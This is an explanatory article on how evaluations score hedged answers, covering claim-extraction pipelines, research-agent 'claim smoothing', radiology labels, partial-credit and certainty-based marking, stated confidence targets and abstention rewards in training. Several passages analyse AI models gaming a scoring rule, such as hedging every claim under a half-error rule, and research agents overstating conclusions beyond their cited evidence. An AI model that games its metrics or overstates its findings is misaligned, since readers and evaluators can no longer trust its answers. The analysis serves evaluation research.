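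An evaluator can check whether a particular grader penalizes hedges by repeating EMBER's test on a small scale, adding "I think" to replies that people have already graded and counting how many grades change. Under SimpleQA's rules, the added hedge should not change any grades.

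## What happens to hedges when a long answer is split into claims

A short-answer grader sees the whole reply, including any hedge. In a long answer, the hedge can disappear during claim extraction, before a grader sees it. Suppose a model's biography of a little-known chemist contains this sentence:

- She was probably born in Lyon and may have studied law.

The sentence makes two hedged claims, one about her birthplace and one about her studies. It goes through up to three steps before it is scored. Extraction splits the sentence into separate statements. Selection removes statements that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice. Checking then compares the remaining statements with a source such as Wikipedia. Some pipelines combine extraction and selection in one prompt, and others have no selection step.

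### Three outcomes for one sentence

Suppose the rest of the biography makes eight unhedged claims, and the source supports six of them. The source also says the chemist was born in Grenoble but doesn't mention law.

If extraction drops the hedges, the checker receives "She was born in Lyon" and "She studied law". The source contradicts the claim about Lyon and doesn't support the one about law, so factual precision is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

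If extraction keeps the hedges, the checker has to decide what would support "She may have studied law". A checker who ignores the hedge and judges only the core claim, as SimpleQA's grader does, will reject it, and the biography again scores 60%. A checker who reads the claim literally could accept it because nothing in the source rules it out, which gives 70%. A still more lenient checker might also accept "probably born in Lyon" because Lyon was the most likely city given the information the model had. That would raise the score to 80%.

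If the pipeline discards both claims as uncheckable, precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The next table adds the case where the source supports both core claims.

| What happens to the hedged claims | Source supports neither | Source supports both |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges dropped | 60% | 80% |
| Hedges kept | 60% to 80% | 80% |
| Claims discarded | 75% | 75% |

Discarding hedged claims raises precision if they are right less often than the other claims, and lowers it if they are right more often. A model that hedges the claims it is more likely to get wrong will therefore usually gain precision. McCready's proposal also gives hedged statements neither credit nor blame, but bases this on a view about what speakers owe their hearers. Here the same effect can result from a decision about which claims can be checked.

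An extractor that drops a hedge can also introduce an error that lowers the model's score. Suppose the biography and its source both say that the chemist was "probably born in Lyon". A strict checker will reject the extracted claim, "She was born in Lyon", because the source says only that this is probable.

### What the published pipelines do

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that most later pipelines build on. They split an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and check each fact against Wikipedia. For an answer y with a set A of atomic facts, the score is

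f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A).

They average this over the questions that the model answers, so abstentions don't count. All facts have equal weight, and the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. This assumption is doubtful for hedged claims and for some unhedged ones. Min and colleagues examined cases where two annotators had disagreed, and found that 16% concerned facts that Wikipedia made highly likely but didn't state. "Probably" would describe these facts accurately, but the annotators could only choose between "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant".

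The extraction prompt is a one-line request followed by eight worked examples. None of the examples contains a hedge, so the prompt's effect on hedges can only be inferred. One example describes an astronaut who served as the back-up command module pilot for a space mission. Its list of facts includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot" and, separately, that he served as the back-up. An extractor that followed this pattern could turn the sentence about the chemist into four facts, stating each claim once with its hedge and once without. If the checker rejected all four, precision would fall to 6 out of 12, or 50%, because the method would count each doubtful claim twice.

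The instructions tell human checkers to mark a fact as supported only if Wikipedia shows that it is "definitely correct", and as not supported if they can't verify it. They would probably mark "She may have studied law" as not supported if Wikipedia didn't mention her education. The instructions also tell checkers to read each fact in the context of the original sentence, so a careful checker could notice a hedge that extraction dropped. The automated version checks the extracted fact against retrieved passages and is less likely to catch a dropped hedge.

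Even a statement about missing evidence can count against a model. In one example from Min and colleagues, the search-based system PerplexityAI wrote that a person's life was not well documented and little information was available. Annotators marked this as not supported. A short-answer grader would usually treat a similar remark as a sign of abstention.

Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) starts from the same extraction prompt with some added instructions. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and checks it with web searches. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction not to change the factual claim, so this step should preserve any hedge still in the claim, but it doesn't restore one that extraction removed.

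VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed to extract only verifiable claims. Its prompt excludes opinions, advice and hypotheticals, and gives "would be" as an example of a hypothetical, but doesn't specify whether a guess about the past counts as one. "She was probably born in Lyon" seems to qualify as a biographical fact, which the extractor is supposed to include, but it could reasonably leave out "may have studied law".

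The clearest evidence of discarding comes from Claimify, a Microsoft Research system with a separate selection step. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) includes an example sentence about organisms that are threatened by logging, mining and other activities and "may not survive much longer" without conservation. Claimify keeps the part about the threats and cuts the part about survival as speculative. The study's guidelines for human annotators also give "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as an example of speculation with no verifiable claim.

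Both examples are about what might happen in future or in general. The chemist's education is different because records could show whether she studied law, and the sentence specifies what to look for. "She studied law" meets Claimify's own definition of a factual claim, which is one that evidence could show to be true or false. If the selection step treats every "may" as speculation, it discards a checkable claim because of how the model phrased it. The step takes three outputs from a language model and keeps a sentence if at least two classify it as having verifiable content, so a borderline sentence could be kept on one run and dropped on another.

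Source hedges can have an even larger effect in Claimify. One sentence in the study begins "According to CNN", praises solar power and adds that it could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years. Claimify discarded the whole sentence because it found two ambiguities that the context didn't resolve: whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's, and which year "10 years from now" referred to. It discards a sentence whenever it finds even one such ambiguity.

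The next table shows how each method would most likely handle the chemist's sentence. The last column is an inference, because none of the published prompts and examples described here settles the case.

| Method | Closest published evidence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | No hedged examples, and one that lists a claim without its qualifier | Drops the hedges or lists both versions |
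| SAFE | The FActScore prompt plus a rewriting step | Drops or keeps the hedges, and seldom discards |
| VeriScore | Excludes hypotheticals | Extracts the birthplace, and may discard "may have studied law" |
| Claimify | Cuts a "may" clause as speculative | Extracts the birthplace, and may discard "may have studied law" |

Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how much each method discards. They ran the methods on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, using GPT-4o as the extractor, and compared the results with human labels. People found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in the final sample. The researchers then broke the sentences into smaller elements and counted how many verifiable elements each method's claims covered. VeriScore missed about 44% of them, while SAFE and Claimify, the researchers' own method, each missed about 12%. SAFE also explicitly included about 74% of the unverifiable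 elements, compared with 11% for Claimify and 3% for VeriScore. The researchers don't report separate figures for hedged sentences, but the large gap between SAFE and VeriScore suggests that a hedged claim is much more likely to reach the checker in SAFE.

This makes it risky to compare factual precision across methods. A model that hedges its weakest claims could score higher under VeriScore, which leaves those claims out, than under SAFE, which keeps them.

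Other recent work has mostly kept the earlier structure. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps its two steps and its assumptions, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. It presents small units as a way to avoid subjective labels for partial support. Small units help when a sentence contains one true claim and one false one, but "She was probably born in Lyon" can't be split any further without losing the doubt about her birthplace.

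Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, combined human raters with an AI system at Google DeepMind that splits a sentence into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. A sentence is accurate only if all its claims are, and the analysis counts ratings of "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate. A doubtful birthplace would therefore make the sentence about the chemist inaccurate even if she had studied law. The rating rules they describe don't mention hedges. Under those rules, human raters count a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. This might lead a rater to mark "may have studied law" as accurate, but a rater could equally choose "unsupported".

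A third approach is to verify every word that modifies a claim. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) did this for summaries of customer-service calls, where a claim might say that a customer was frustrated or chose a plan for a particular reason. Annotators had to find evidence for each descriptive word and for the relations between the parts of the claim. With these rules, their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.58. It reached 0.82 only after the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way, including 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations.

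If annotators applied this approach to hedges, they would have to find evidence for "probably" as well as for Lyon. The published guidelines don't require this. The removed claims are also the ones where a hedge would have been most useful. In one, the customer had said she was "concerned", and annotators disagreed about whether that meant she was frustrated. "The customer may have been frustrated" would have been a fair summary, but a benchmark without such cases can't test whether a grader would recognise that.

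### How often extraction loses a hedge

Dropping a hedge misreports what the model wrote, whether or not the core claim is true. Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test should detect this error. An extracted claim passes if it must be true whenever the source text is true. "She was born in Lyon" fails because the chemist could have been born elsewhere, even if Lyon was the most probable place.

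By this measure, 99.2% of VeriScore's claims passed, compared with 99.0% of Claimify's, 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of those from a fourth method, DnD. GPT-4o made these judgements, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of the 80 claims they checked by hand.

Assuming GPT-4o treated a dropped hedge as a failure, these figures limit how many extracted claims can have lost a hedge, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a hedge survives. Suppose an extractor produces 1,000 claims, 30 of them from hedged text, and drops the hedge from all 30. If it makes no other mistakes, 97% of its claims will still pass, slightly better than SAFE's result. VeriScore and Claimify may also do well partly because they discard speculative text, which then can't produce claims that fail the test.

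Their test for missing context doesn't help with lost hedges either. It compares a claim with a fuller version to see whether the added context would change the verdict. The original claim must follow from the fuller version, as "John Smith supports government regulations" follows from a sentence that adds where he said so. But "She was born in Lyon" doesn't follow from "She was probably born in Lyon", so the fuller version can't include a hedge that was lost in extraction.

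A direct measurement would start with sentences known to contain hedges and count how many extracted claims keep the hedge, how many lose it, and how many sentences yield no claim. It would need to report "may", "probably" and "reportedly" separately, because a selection step could treat them very differently. A pipeline could avoid losing hedges by storing the core claim and the hedge in separate fields, much as Goldin and colleagues' scheme for parliamentary debates puts them in separate layers. The checker could then judge whether the chemist was born in Lyon, and the evaluator could decide afterwards how much "probably" should matter.

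### When a summary is more certain than its sources

Summaries and research reports can lose hedges in the same way. A scientific paper might say that a treatment helped most patients in one trial, and a summary might say that the treatment helps patients. The summary reads as more certain because it drops the limits on the finding, even though neither sentence contains "probably".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this change in about 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Most of the models generalized more broadly than the texts they summarized. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' odds of overgeneralizing were nearly five times as high (odds ratio 4.85). An odds ratio can sound larger than the difference in rates behind it. If people overgeneralized in 20% of summaries, for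 example, the models' rate would be about 55%.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines longer reports that draw on many documents. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. Ordinary claim checking can miss this, because a checker may mark a conclusion as supported if one cited paper supports it, even when other documents the report cites contradict it or limit it to certain conditions.

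SmoothScore first extracts the main conclusions of a report. Under its extraction prompt, the model takes one to three whole sentences at a time and must keep every hedge, number and condition. The prompt describes keeping only the assertive half of a hedged statement as "the worst possible error", and the model must skip the conclusion if it can't include the rest. This is almost the reverse of splitting text into the smallest possible facts. But the extraction removes attributions such as "according to" and "studies show", so source hedges still disappear.

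One language model then searches the cited documents for evidence in favour of each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A judge, GPT-5, reads the evidence from both and gives a score from 1 to 5 according to how much of the conclusion would have to change:

- 1: nothing
- 2: an added caveat
- 3: a change to an important part, such as its scope or certainty
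- 4: a substantially narrower or more mixed conclusion
- 5: a different conclusion

Under the rubric, "the claim's hedges are part of its wording". A few failures don't refute a claim that a method "can work", but one sound counterexample refutes a claim that it "always works". SimpleQA's grader would ignore that difference. SmoothScore measures whether the evidence justifies how strongly the report states a claim, not whether the core claim is true, so an unhedged conclusion from mixed evidence counts as a fault even if later research confirms it.

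One report, for instance, claimed that a method for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data, while strictly preserving privacy. Its sources showed that the method reduces the problem, but that performance still gets worse as the data differ more and privacy attacks remain possible. The claim scored 5. The wording "can reduce the problem" would have been much closer to the evidence.

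Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or higher. On the largest set of questions, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand, and the GPT-5 judge gave the same score as one of them 56% of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other. That researcher also gave 3 or higher to 62% of the claims the judge scored 3 or higher. Two other judge models ranked the three systems in this sample the same way but gave noticeably higher scores.

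This may be partly because the systems had often not read what they cited. On the same questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. The researchers then gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Conclusions scoring 3 or higher | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
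|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Neither change was enough alone, which makes sense if a model repeats a qualification only when it is in the input and the instructions call for it. The instructions worked less well without the documents, which suggests that they did more than make the models generally cautious. Caution may still explain part of the effect, since SmoothScore penalizes conclusions that are too strong but not ones that are too weak.

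### Three ways to count "possible pneumonia"

Radiologists often hedge, so researchers who train and test software using their reports have had to decide what the hedges mean. In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford released 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports. The program marked mentions of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain, and "possible pneumonia" counted as uncertain. It marked pneumonia as uncertain in 15,658 studies and as positive in only 4,576.

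The researchers trained image classifiers under several rules for the uncertain label: ignore it, count it as absent or count it as present. They tested the classifiers on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. The table gives the AUROC for telling X-rays with a condition from those without it. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation means that its air spaces have filled, usually with fluid.

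| Treatment of "uncertain" | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| Counted as absent | 0.811 | 0.932 |
| Counted as present | 0.858 | 0.899 |

Counting uncertain mentions as present gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation, although with only 200 studies the difference for consolidation was not statistically significant. Irvin and colleagues suggest that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" often mean it is the most likely explanation. Radiologists also write phrases like "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program marks as uncertain for both conditions, and many of these cases turned out to be atelectasis. The uncertain label covered both favoured explanations and less likely alternatives, and a pipeline that treats all its hedged claims alike can also fail to separate the two.

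Evaluators of models that write radiology reports must also choose how to count uncertain findings. One common method runs a labelling program such as CheXbert on both the model's report and the radiologist's, and compares the labels. CheXbert can label a finding "uncertain", so an evaluator who wants a simple present-or-absent score has to count that label as one or the other. Suppose the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" in 100 reports and the model wrote "pneumonia" in all of them. The model made no errors if uncertain counts as present and 100 false diagnoses if it counts as absent, but neither score shows that the model left out the radiologist's doubt.

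Graders based on language models don't necessarily solve this. GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024, counts six kinds of error in a generated report: a false finding, a missing finding, the wrong location, the wrong severity, a comparison the radiologist didn't make, and an omitted comparison. It has no category for the wrong degree of certainty. To penalize "pneumonia" in place of "possible pneumonia", a grader would have to call it a false finding or treat certainty as part of severity.

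Some newer work tries to preserve the differences between hedges. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranks common hedging phrases with the help of language models and medical experts, and uses the ranking to give each finding a probability. "Possible pneumonia" and "probable pneumonia" would then have different probabilities, and an evaluator could penalize a model for replacing one with the other.

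## Fixed partial credit and the behaviour it rewards

When a pipeline preserves a hedge, the evaluator still has to decide how much the hedge should change the score. The simplest method fixes the points in advance for each combination of wording and outcome, so a hedged answer earns a set amount if it is right and loses a set amount if it is wrong.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first public draft of the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, puts the possible outcomes in order from best to worst:

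1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The draft also recommends that a model say something like "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. OpenAI meant the document partly as guidance for the people who create training data. The ranking gives hedges some weight, whereas SimpleQA's grader ignores them.

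### Why a ranking is not enough

A hedge gives up some credit if the answer is right and avoids some of the penalty if it is wrong. Whether a model should hedge therefore depends on the size of those two amounts and on how likely the answer is to be right, not just on the order of the outcomes.

In a 2023 talk (UC Berkeley EECS recording, chapter "When should you hedge"), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued, according to The Decoder, that example answers can teach a model how to express doubt but not when to do so. He looked to reinforcement learning for that, in which the model receives a reward for each answer it produces. He also said that OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but gave no useful signal of how much better the preferred answer was. A ranking of five outcomes also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another until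 each is given a number.

Goldberg (2023) expanded Schulman's argument in a post. The people who write example answers don't know which facts a model has learned, and training it to copy a right answer it doesn't know encourages it to make answers up. Rewarding the model based on whether its own answers are right discourages this, because invented answers are usually wrong. Goldberg suggests a very high reward for right answers, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, but warns that this is hard to get right because the model may learn to say "I don't know" too often. His scheme has one outcome between right and wrong, whereas OpenAI's ranking has three.

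### When a hedge pays

Suppose a flat answer earns r1 points if it is right and w1 if it is wrong, a hedged answer earns r2 or w2, and silence earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, it can expect:

- flat answer: p × r1 + (1 − p) × w1
- hedged answer: p × r2 + (1 − p) × w2
- silence: 0

Dropping the hedge gains r1 − r2 if the answer is right and loses w2 − w1 if it is wrong. The flat answer is therefore better than the hedged one when

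p > (w2 − w1) / ((w2 − w1) + (r1 − r2)).

By the same reasoning, the hedged answer is better than silence when

p > −w2 / (r2 − w2).

An evaluator who follows OpenAI's ranking might award 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.5 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −2 for a confident wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the best policy is to give no answer when p is below 50% (0.5 / 1), hedge when p is between 50% and 75% (1.5 / 2), and answer confidently when p is above 75%. The next table shows the expected points at three levels of confidence.

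| Chance of being right | Flat | Hedged | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

These point values give the model only a weak reason to hedge. A model that never hedged, staying silent below 67% confidence and answering flatly above it, would lose at most 0.17 points per question compared with the best policy. It would lose points only on questions where its confidence was between 50% and 75%. An evaluator who wants hedges to matter more has to widen that range or increase the points at stake within it.

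Other numbers that respect the same ranking can reward very different behaviour. All three sets of points in this table give silence 0.

| Flat right | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Flat wrong | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Silent below 50%, hedge from 50% to 75%, flat above |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −2 | Silent below 10%, hedge from 10% to 95%, flat above |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1 | Silent below 50%, flat above, never hedge |

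The second set rewards a model for writing "I think it was Chicago" when it gives Chicago a 15% chance. Under van Elswyk's norm, this misuses the words, because a speaker should say "I think" only if she thinks so. Under the third set, hedging is never the best choice, because a hedged answer has a higher expected score than no answer only above 71% confidence, and at that level an unhedged answer scores higher than both.

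An evaluator can also work backwards from the policy they want. Suppose a model should start hedging at 50% confidence and answering flatly at 90%. If a hedged right answer earns 0.5, a hedged wrong one must lose 0.5 and a flat wrong one 5. If a hedged right answer earns 0.9, the penalties are 0.9 and 1.8. Both schemes give the same thresholds, so the evaluator must choose between them on other grounds, such as how much more harm a confident error does than a hedged one.

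"Possibly" needs its own points to mean something different from "I think". Suppose an evaluator extends the first set in the table by giving a "possibly" answer 0.2 if it is right and −0.05 if it is wrong. The model should now stay silent below 20% confidence, say "possibly" from 20% to 60%, say "I think" from 60% to 75% and answer flatly above that. The new option takes over part of the range where "I think" was best, so an evaluator must recheck the other levels after adding one. With more levels, the scheme approaches a continuous score for stated probabilities.

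All these thresholds depend on the grader classifying the wording correctly. Under the first set, a grader that missed "I think" in a wrong answer would deduct 2 points instead of 0.5. If this happened often enough, hedging would no longer improve the score.

### Why counting half an error fails

A common first compromise is to count a hedged falsehood as half an error and change nothing else. A hedged truth then earns as much as a flat one, so r1 equals r2. The first formula gives a threshold of (w2 − w1) / (w2 − w1), which is 1, so hedging is better than answering flatly at every probability below certainty.

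Suppose a true claim scores 1 whether or not it is hedged, a flat false claim scores 0, and a hedged false claim scores 0.5. Hedging then never lowers the score, and it adds half a point whenever the claim is false. A model that is 99% sure of a claim can expect 0.99 points by stating it flatly and 0.995 by adding "I think". The gain is tiny, but a model that maximizes its score will hedge everything it isn't certain of. Reducing the partial credit to 0.25 or 0.1 would shrink the gain but not remove it.

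The discount can also encourage a model to answer when it is less sure. Suppose right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers lose 1 and silence earns 0. Without hedging, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. If a hedged wrong answer loses only 0.5, the model should give a hedged answer whenever it is more than 33% sure. A discount meant to recognise warnings therefore leads to more false claims, all of them hedged.

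Half an error may still be a fair estimate of the harm a hedged falsehood does to a reader. But it is a mistake to count the benefit of hedging a false claim without also counting the drawback of hedging a true one. Even if the answer is correct, someone who reads "I think it was St. Louis" has to look it up or rely on it less than they safely could. OpenAI's ranking accounts for this by placing a hedged right answer below a confident one.

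The deduction for hedging a true claim can be small. If hedging reduces the penalty for a false claim by d, and the evaluator wants claims stated without a hedge when their probability of being true is above q, the deduction should be d × (1 − q) / q. If d is half a point and q is 90%, the deduction is about 0.06, so a hedged true claim would earn 0.94. If q is 75%, it would earn 0.83.

A model that is honestly unsure can expect a higher score if it says "I think", so taking points from it when it turns out to be right is less unfair than it may seem. At 80% confidence and with a penalty of 0.06, the model can expect about 0.86 points from a hedged claim and 0.80 from a flat one. By hedging, it loses a little on the claims that turn out true and gains more on those that turn out false. A model loses overall only if it hedges claims it is nearly certain of.

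The opposite mistake is to penalize hedging in both cases, as GPT-4o did when it graded answers in the EMBER tests. Under such a grader, a model scores best by never hedging.

### Long answers

Long answers complicate these sums. According to The Decoder, Schulman pointed out that a long answer usually mixes right and wrong information, which makes it hard to produce a reliable reward. An evaluator could score each claim separately, but would still have to choose whether to add or average the points.

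The thresholds above apply when a response is scored by its total points, since leaving out a claim adds 0, but not when it is scored by its average. Suppose a biography contains nine true, unhedged claims, each worth 1 point, and the model could add a tenth that is 70% likely to be true. Under the first set of points, hedging the tenth claim has an expected score of 0.2. Including it raises the expected total from 9 to 9.2 but lowers the expected average from 1 to 0.92, so a model scored on its average should leave it out. Factual precision is an average and has this effect even without partial credit. A total has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by adding easy claims that nobody needed.

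The half-error rule fails whether claim scores are summed or averaged. Adding "I think" leaves the number of claims unchanged, so a hedge that carries no penalty raises both the expected total and the expected average.

### Certainty-based marking in examinations

Examiners have used fixed points to score students' confidence. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed certainty-based marking, in which students answer each question and then choose one of three certainty levels. Moodle, an online teaching platform that includes the scheme, lists the marks on its help page, *Using certainty-based marking*.

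| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 (mid) | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score when the student is more than two-thirds sure. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one mark or loses four, so that move requires more than four-fifths certainty to raise the expected score. A student who is 90% sure can expect 0.9 marks at level 1, 1.6 at level 2 and 2.1 at level 3. A student who knows the material will therefore score much lower by choosing level 1 for every answer, an effect the half-error rule fails to achieve.

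The scheme gives students no reason to leave a question blank, because a blank and a wrong answer at level 1 both score 0. This suits an examination, where nobody will act on a student's guess. Language models marked the same way would never abstain, and readers would get a low-certainty guess on every question the models were unsure of. A small penalty for a wrong answer at level 1 would fix this. If a wrong answer scored −0.25, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 20%.

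The Physiological Society's *Confidence-Based Marking*, citing Gardner-Medwin and Gahan (2003), reports that students' confidence-based marks are more reliable and valid than a simple count of right answers. This is because uncertain answers depend heavily on luck, so giving them less weight removes some of the noise. It also reports no evidence of gender bias among practised students. Such bias could arise if one group were consistently more hesitant than another at the same level of knowledge. Gardner-Medwin's *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (2013) likewise reports better statistical reliability, and adds that in self-tests the scheme encourages students to reflect on their reasons for an answer. Much of this evidence comes from people who developed or promoted the scheme, but teachers elsewhere have tried it too. Schoendorfer and Emmett's *Use of certainty-based marking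 in a second-year medical student cohort* (2012) describes a pilot at the University of Queensland.

Students who practise with a marking scheme learn the marks in advance and can adjust to them over several tests. But there is no particular reason to expect a language model that has never been given the points to say "I think" at 60% confidence rather than 90%. A poor score could then mean that the model's confidence is unreliable, or only that its wording doesn't match the evaluator's thresholds.

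Certainty-based marking also removes the need to interpret words. According to Moodle, the scheme doesn't use labels such as "sure" and "very sure" because they mean different things to different people. Students instead choose a number with known consequences. An evaluator who applies fixed points to ordinary prose has to decide whether "I believe", "most likely" and "it might be" express the same level of certainty, so a model can be penalized for wording that another evaluator would have put one level lower.

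### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer before it responds. They note that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Under that rule, a guess might earn a point but "I don't know" cannot, so abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a reply containing a hallucination.

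"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests adding an instruction to each question that sets a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is therefore 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Setting the target to 0 removes the penalty and amounts to an instruction to guess, which Epoch AI now gives models when it runs SimpleQA Verified.

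Kalai and colleagues note that several Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. They argue that it matters whether the question states the confidence threshold, because higher penalties favour more cautious models and developers would struggle to agree on a hidden threshold. If the question states the threshold, a single model can adjust to it and perform best at every setting. The exact thresholds then matter less, and evaluators could even choose them at random.

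The researchers also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs, to adopt these targets. They argue that a separate hallucination test will have little influence if developers mainly compete on benchmarks that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration". A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the confidence target is 75% and decline when the target is 90%. Evaluators can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a percentage. The proposal does not guarantee that a model will behave this way, and the researchers leave open whether existing models do.

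The paper deals only briefly with hedges. Kalai and colleagues call its three scoring categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") a "false trichotomy" because they ignore degrees of uncertainty, but defend them as a practical improvement on having just two. They also note that a model can signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question, and that numerical probabilities can sound unnatural, as when a speaker claims to be "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

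This leaves "I think Chicago" without a score of its own. If a grader counts it as an answer, the hedge has no effect, as in SimpleQA. If a grader counts it as "I don't know", the model avoids the penalty while still naming a city. Counting it as an answer fits the proposal better, because the target already sets how confident the model must be to answer. A reader who set the target at 75% would know that a well-behaved model was at least 75% confident in any answer it gave, with or without "I think".

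In effect, the confidence target in the question now gives the reader the information that a hedge would have added to the answer. An evaluator could recover a rough confidence level by asking the same question at several targets. A model that answers at 50% and 75% but declines at 90% has indicated a confidence between 75% and 90%. A single target works less well for a biography, where it applies to dozens of claims. A reader who wants the likely birthplace as well as the certain facts needs the model to mark which claims are uncertain.

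A stated confidence target can also lead a model to make a weaker claim that it is surer of. Kalai and colleagues describe the aim as the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, and contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A model that is 30% sure of the date but 95% sure of the season could meet a 90% target by giving only the season. This works for dates and quantities, but a question such as which city hosted the Olympics often has no natural weaker answer.

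### Training with a middle reward

The same points can serve as a reward in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the three-level version, with abstention in the middle, to 2019 work on question answering by Godin and colleagues. They reported better precision and fewer hallucinations. *TruthRL* (2025) applies this version to current language models, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula for silence, answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%.

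*TruthRL* trains models with GRPO, which samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If three of four replies are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the other three are right, the average is 0.75 and the abstention becomes less likely. The paper compares this with a two-level reward that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and so does not favour "I don't know" over a falsehood. With the three-level reward, the share of abstentions rose during training in groups where abstaining was favoured, and fell in groups that contained both an abstention and at least one right answer. The model was therefore learning to abstain selectively.

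*TruthRL* gives its middle reward to abstentions, so these results are only indirect evidence about hedged answers. The same arithmetic still shows how the half-error rule would affect training. Suppose all four replies wrongly say Chicago and two of them add "I think". The hedged replies earn 0.5 and the flat ones 0, so training makes the hedge more likely. If all four correctly say St. Louis, they all earn 1, so training does not make flat answers more likely again. Over many questions, the hedge would spread to answers that the model knows well. If hedged correct answers earned less than flat ones, training would favour flat replies whenever the answer is right, because their reward would be above average.

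Training can also go wrong when the points are sensible. If a model abstains in every sampled reply to a question, all the rewards are 0 and none is above average, so training does not push the model to try an answer. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses how training with error penalties can collapse when a model is allowed to abstain. A similar problem would arise if a model hedged in every sampled reply, because there would be no unhedged replies to compare with. Goldberg describes the reverse problem at the start of training, when a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it and so may first need examples to copy.

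The threshold formulas also treat each question separately, but updating a model for one kind of question can affect its answers to others. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines this with tasks that include judging whether programs are correct or buggy. Raising the ratio of the reward for honesty to the reward for bluffing should help in principle, but updates driven by the buggy programs also shifted the models' verdicts on correct ones. Above a certain ratio, a model starts to call correct programs buggy. On the programming task, almost no ratio made honesty rise from the start without this side effect.

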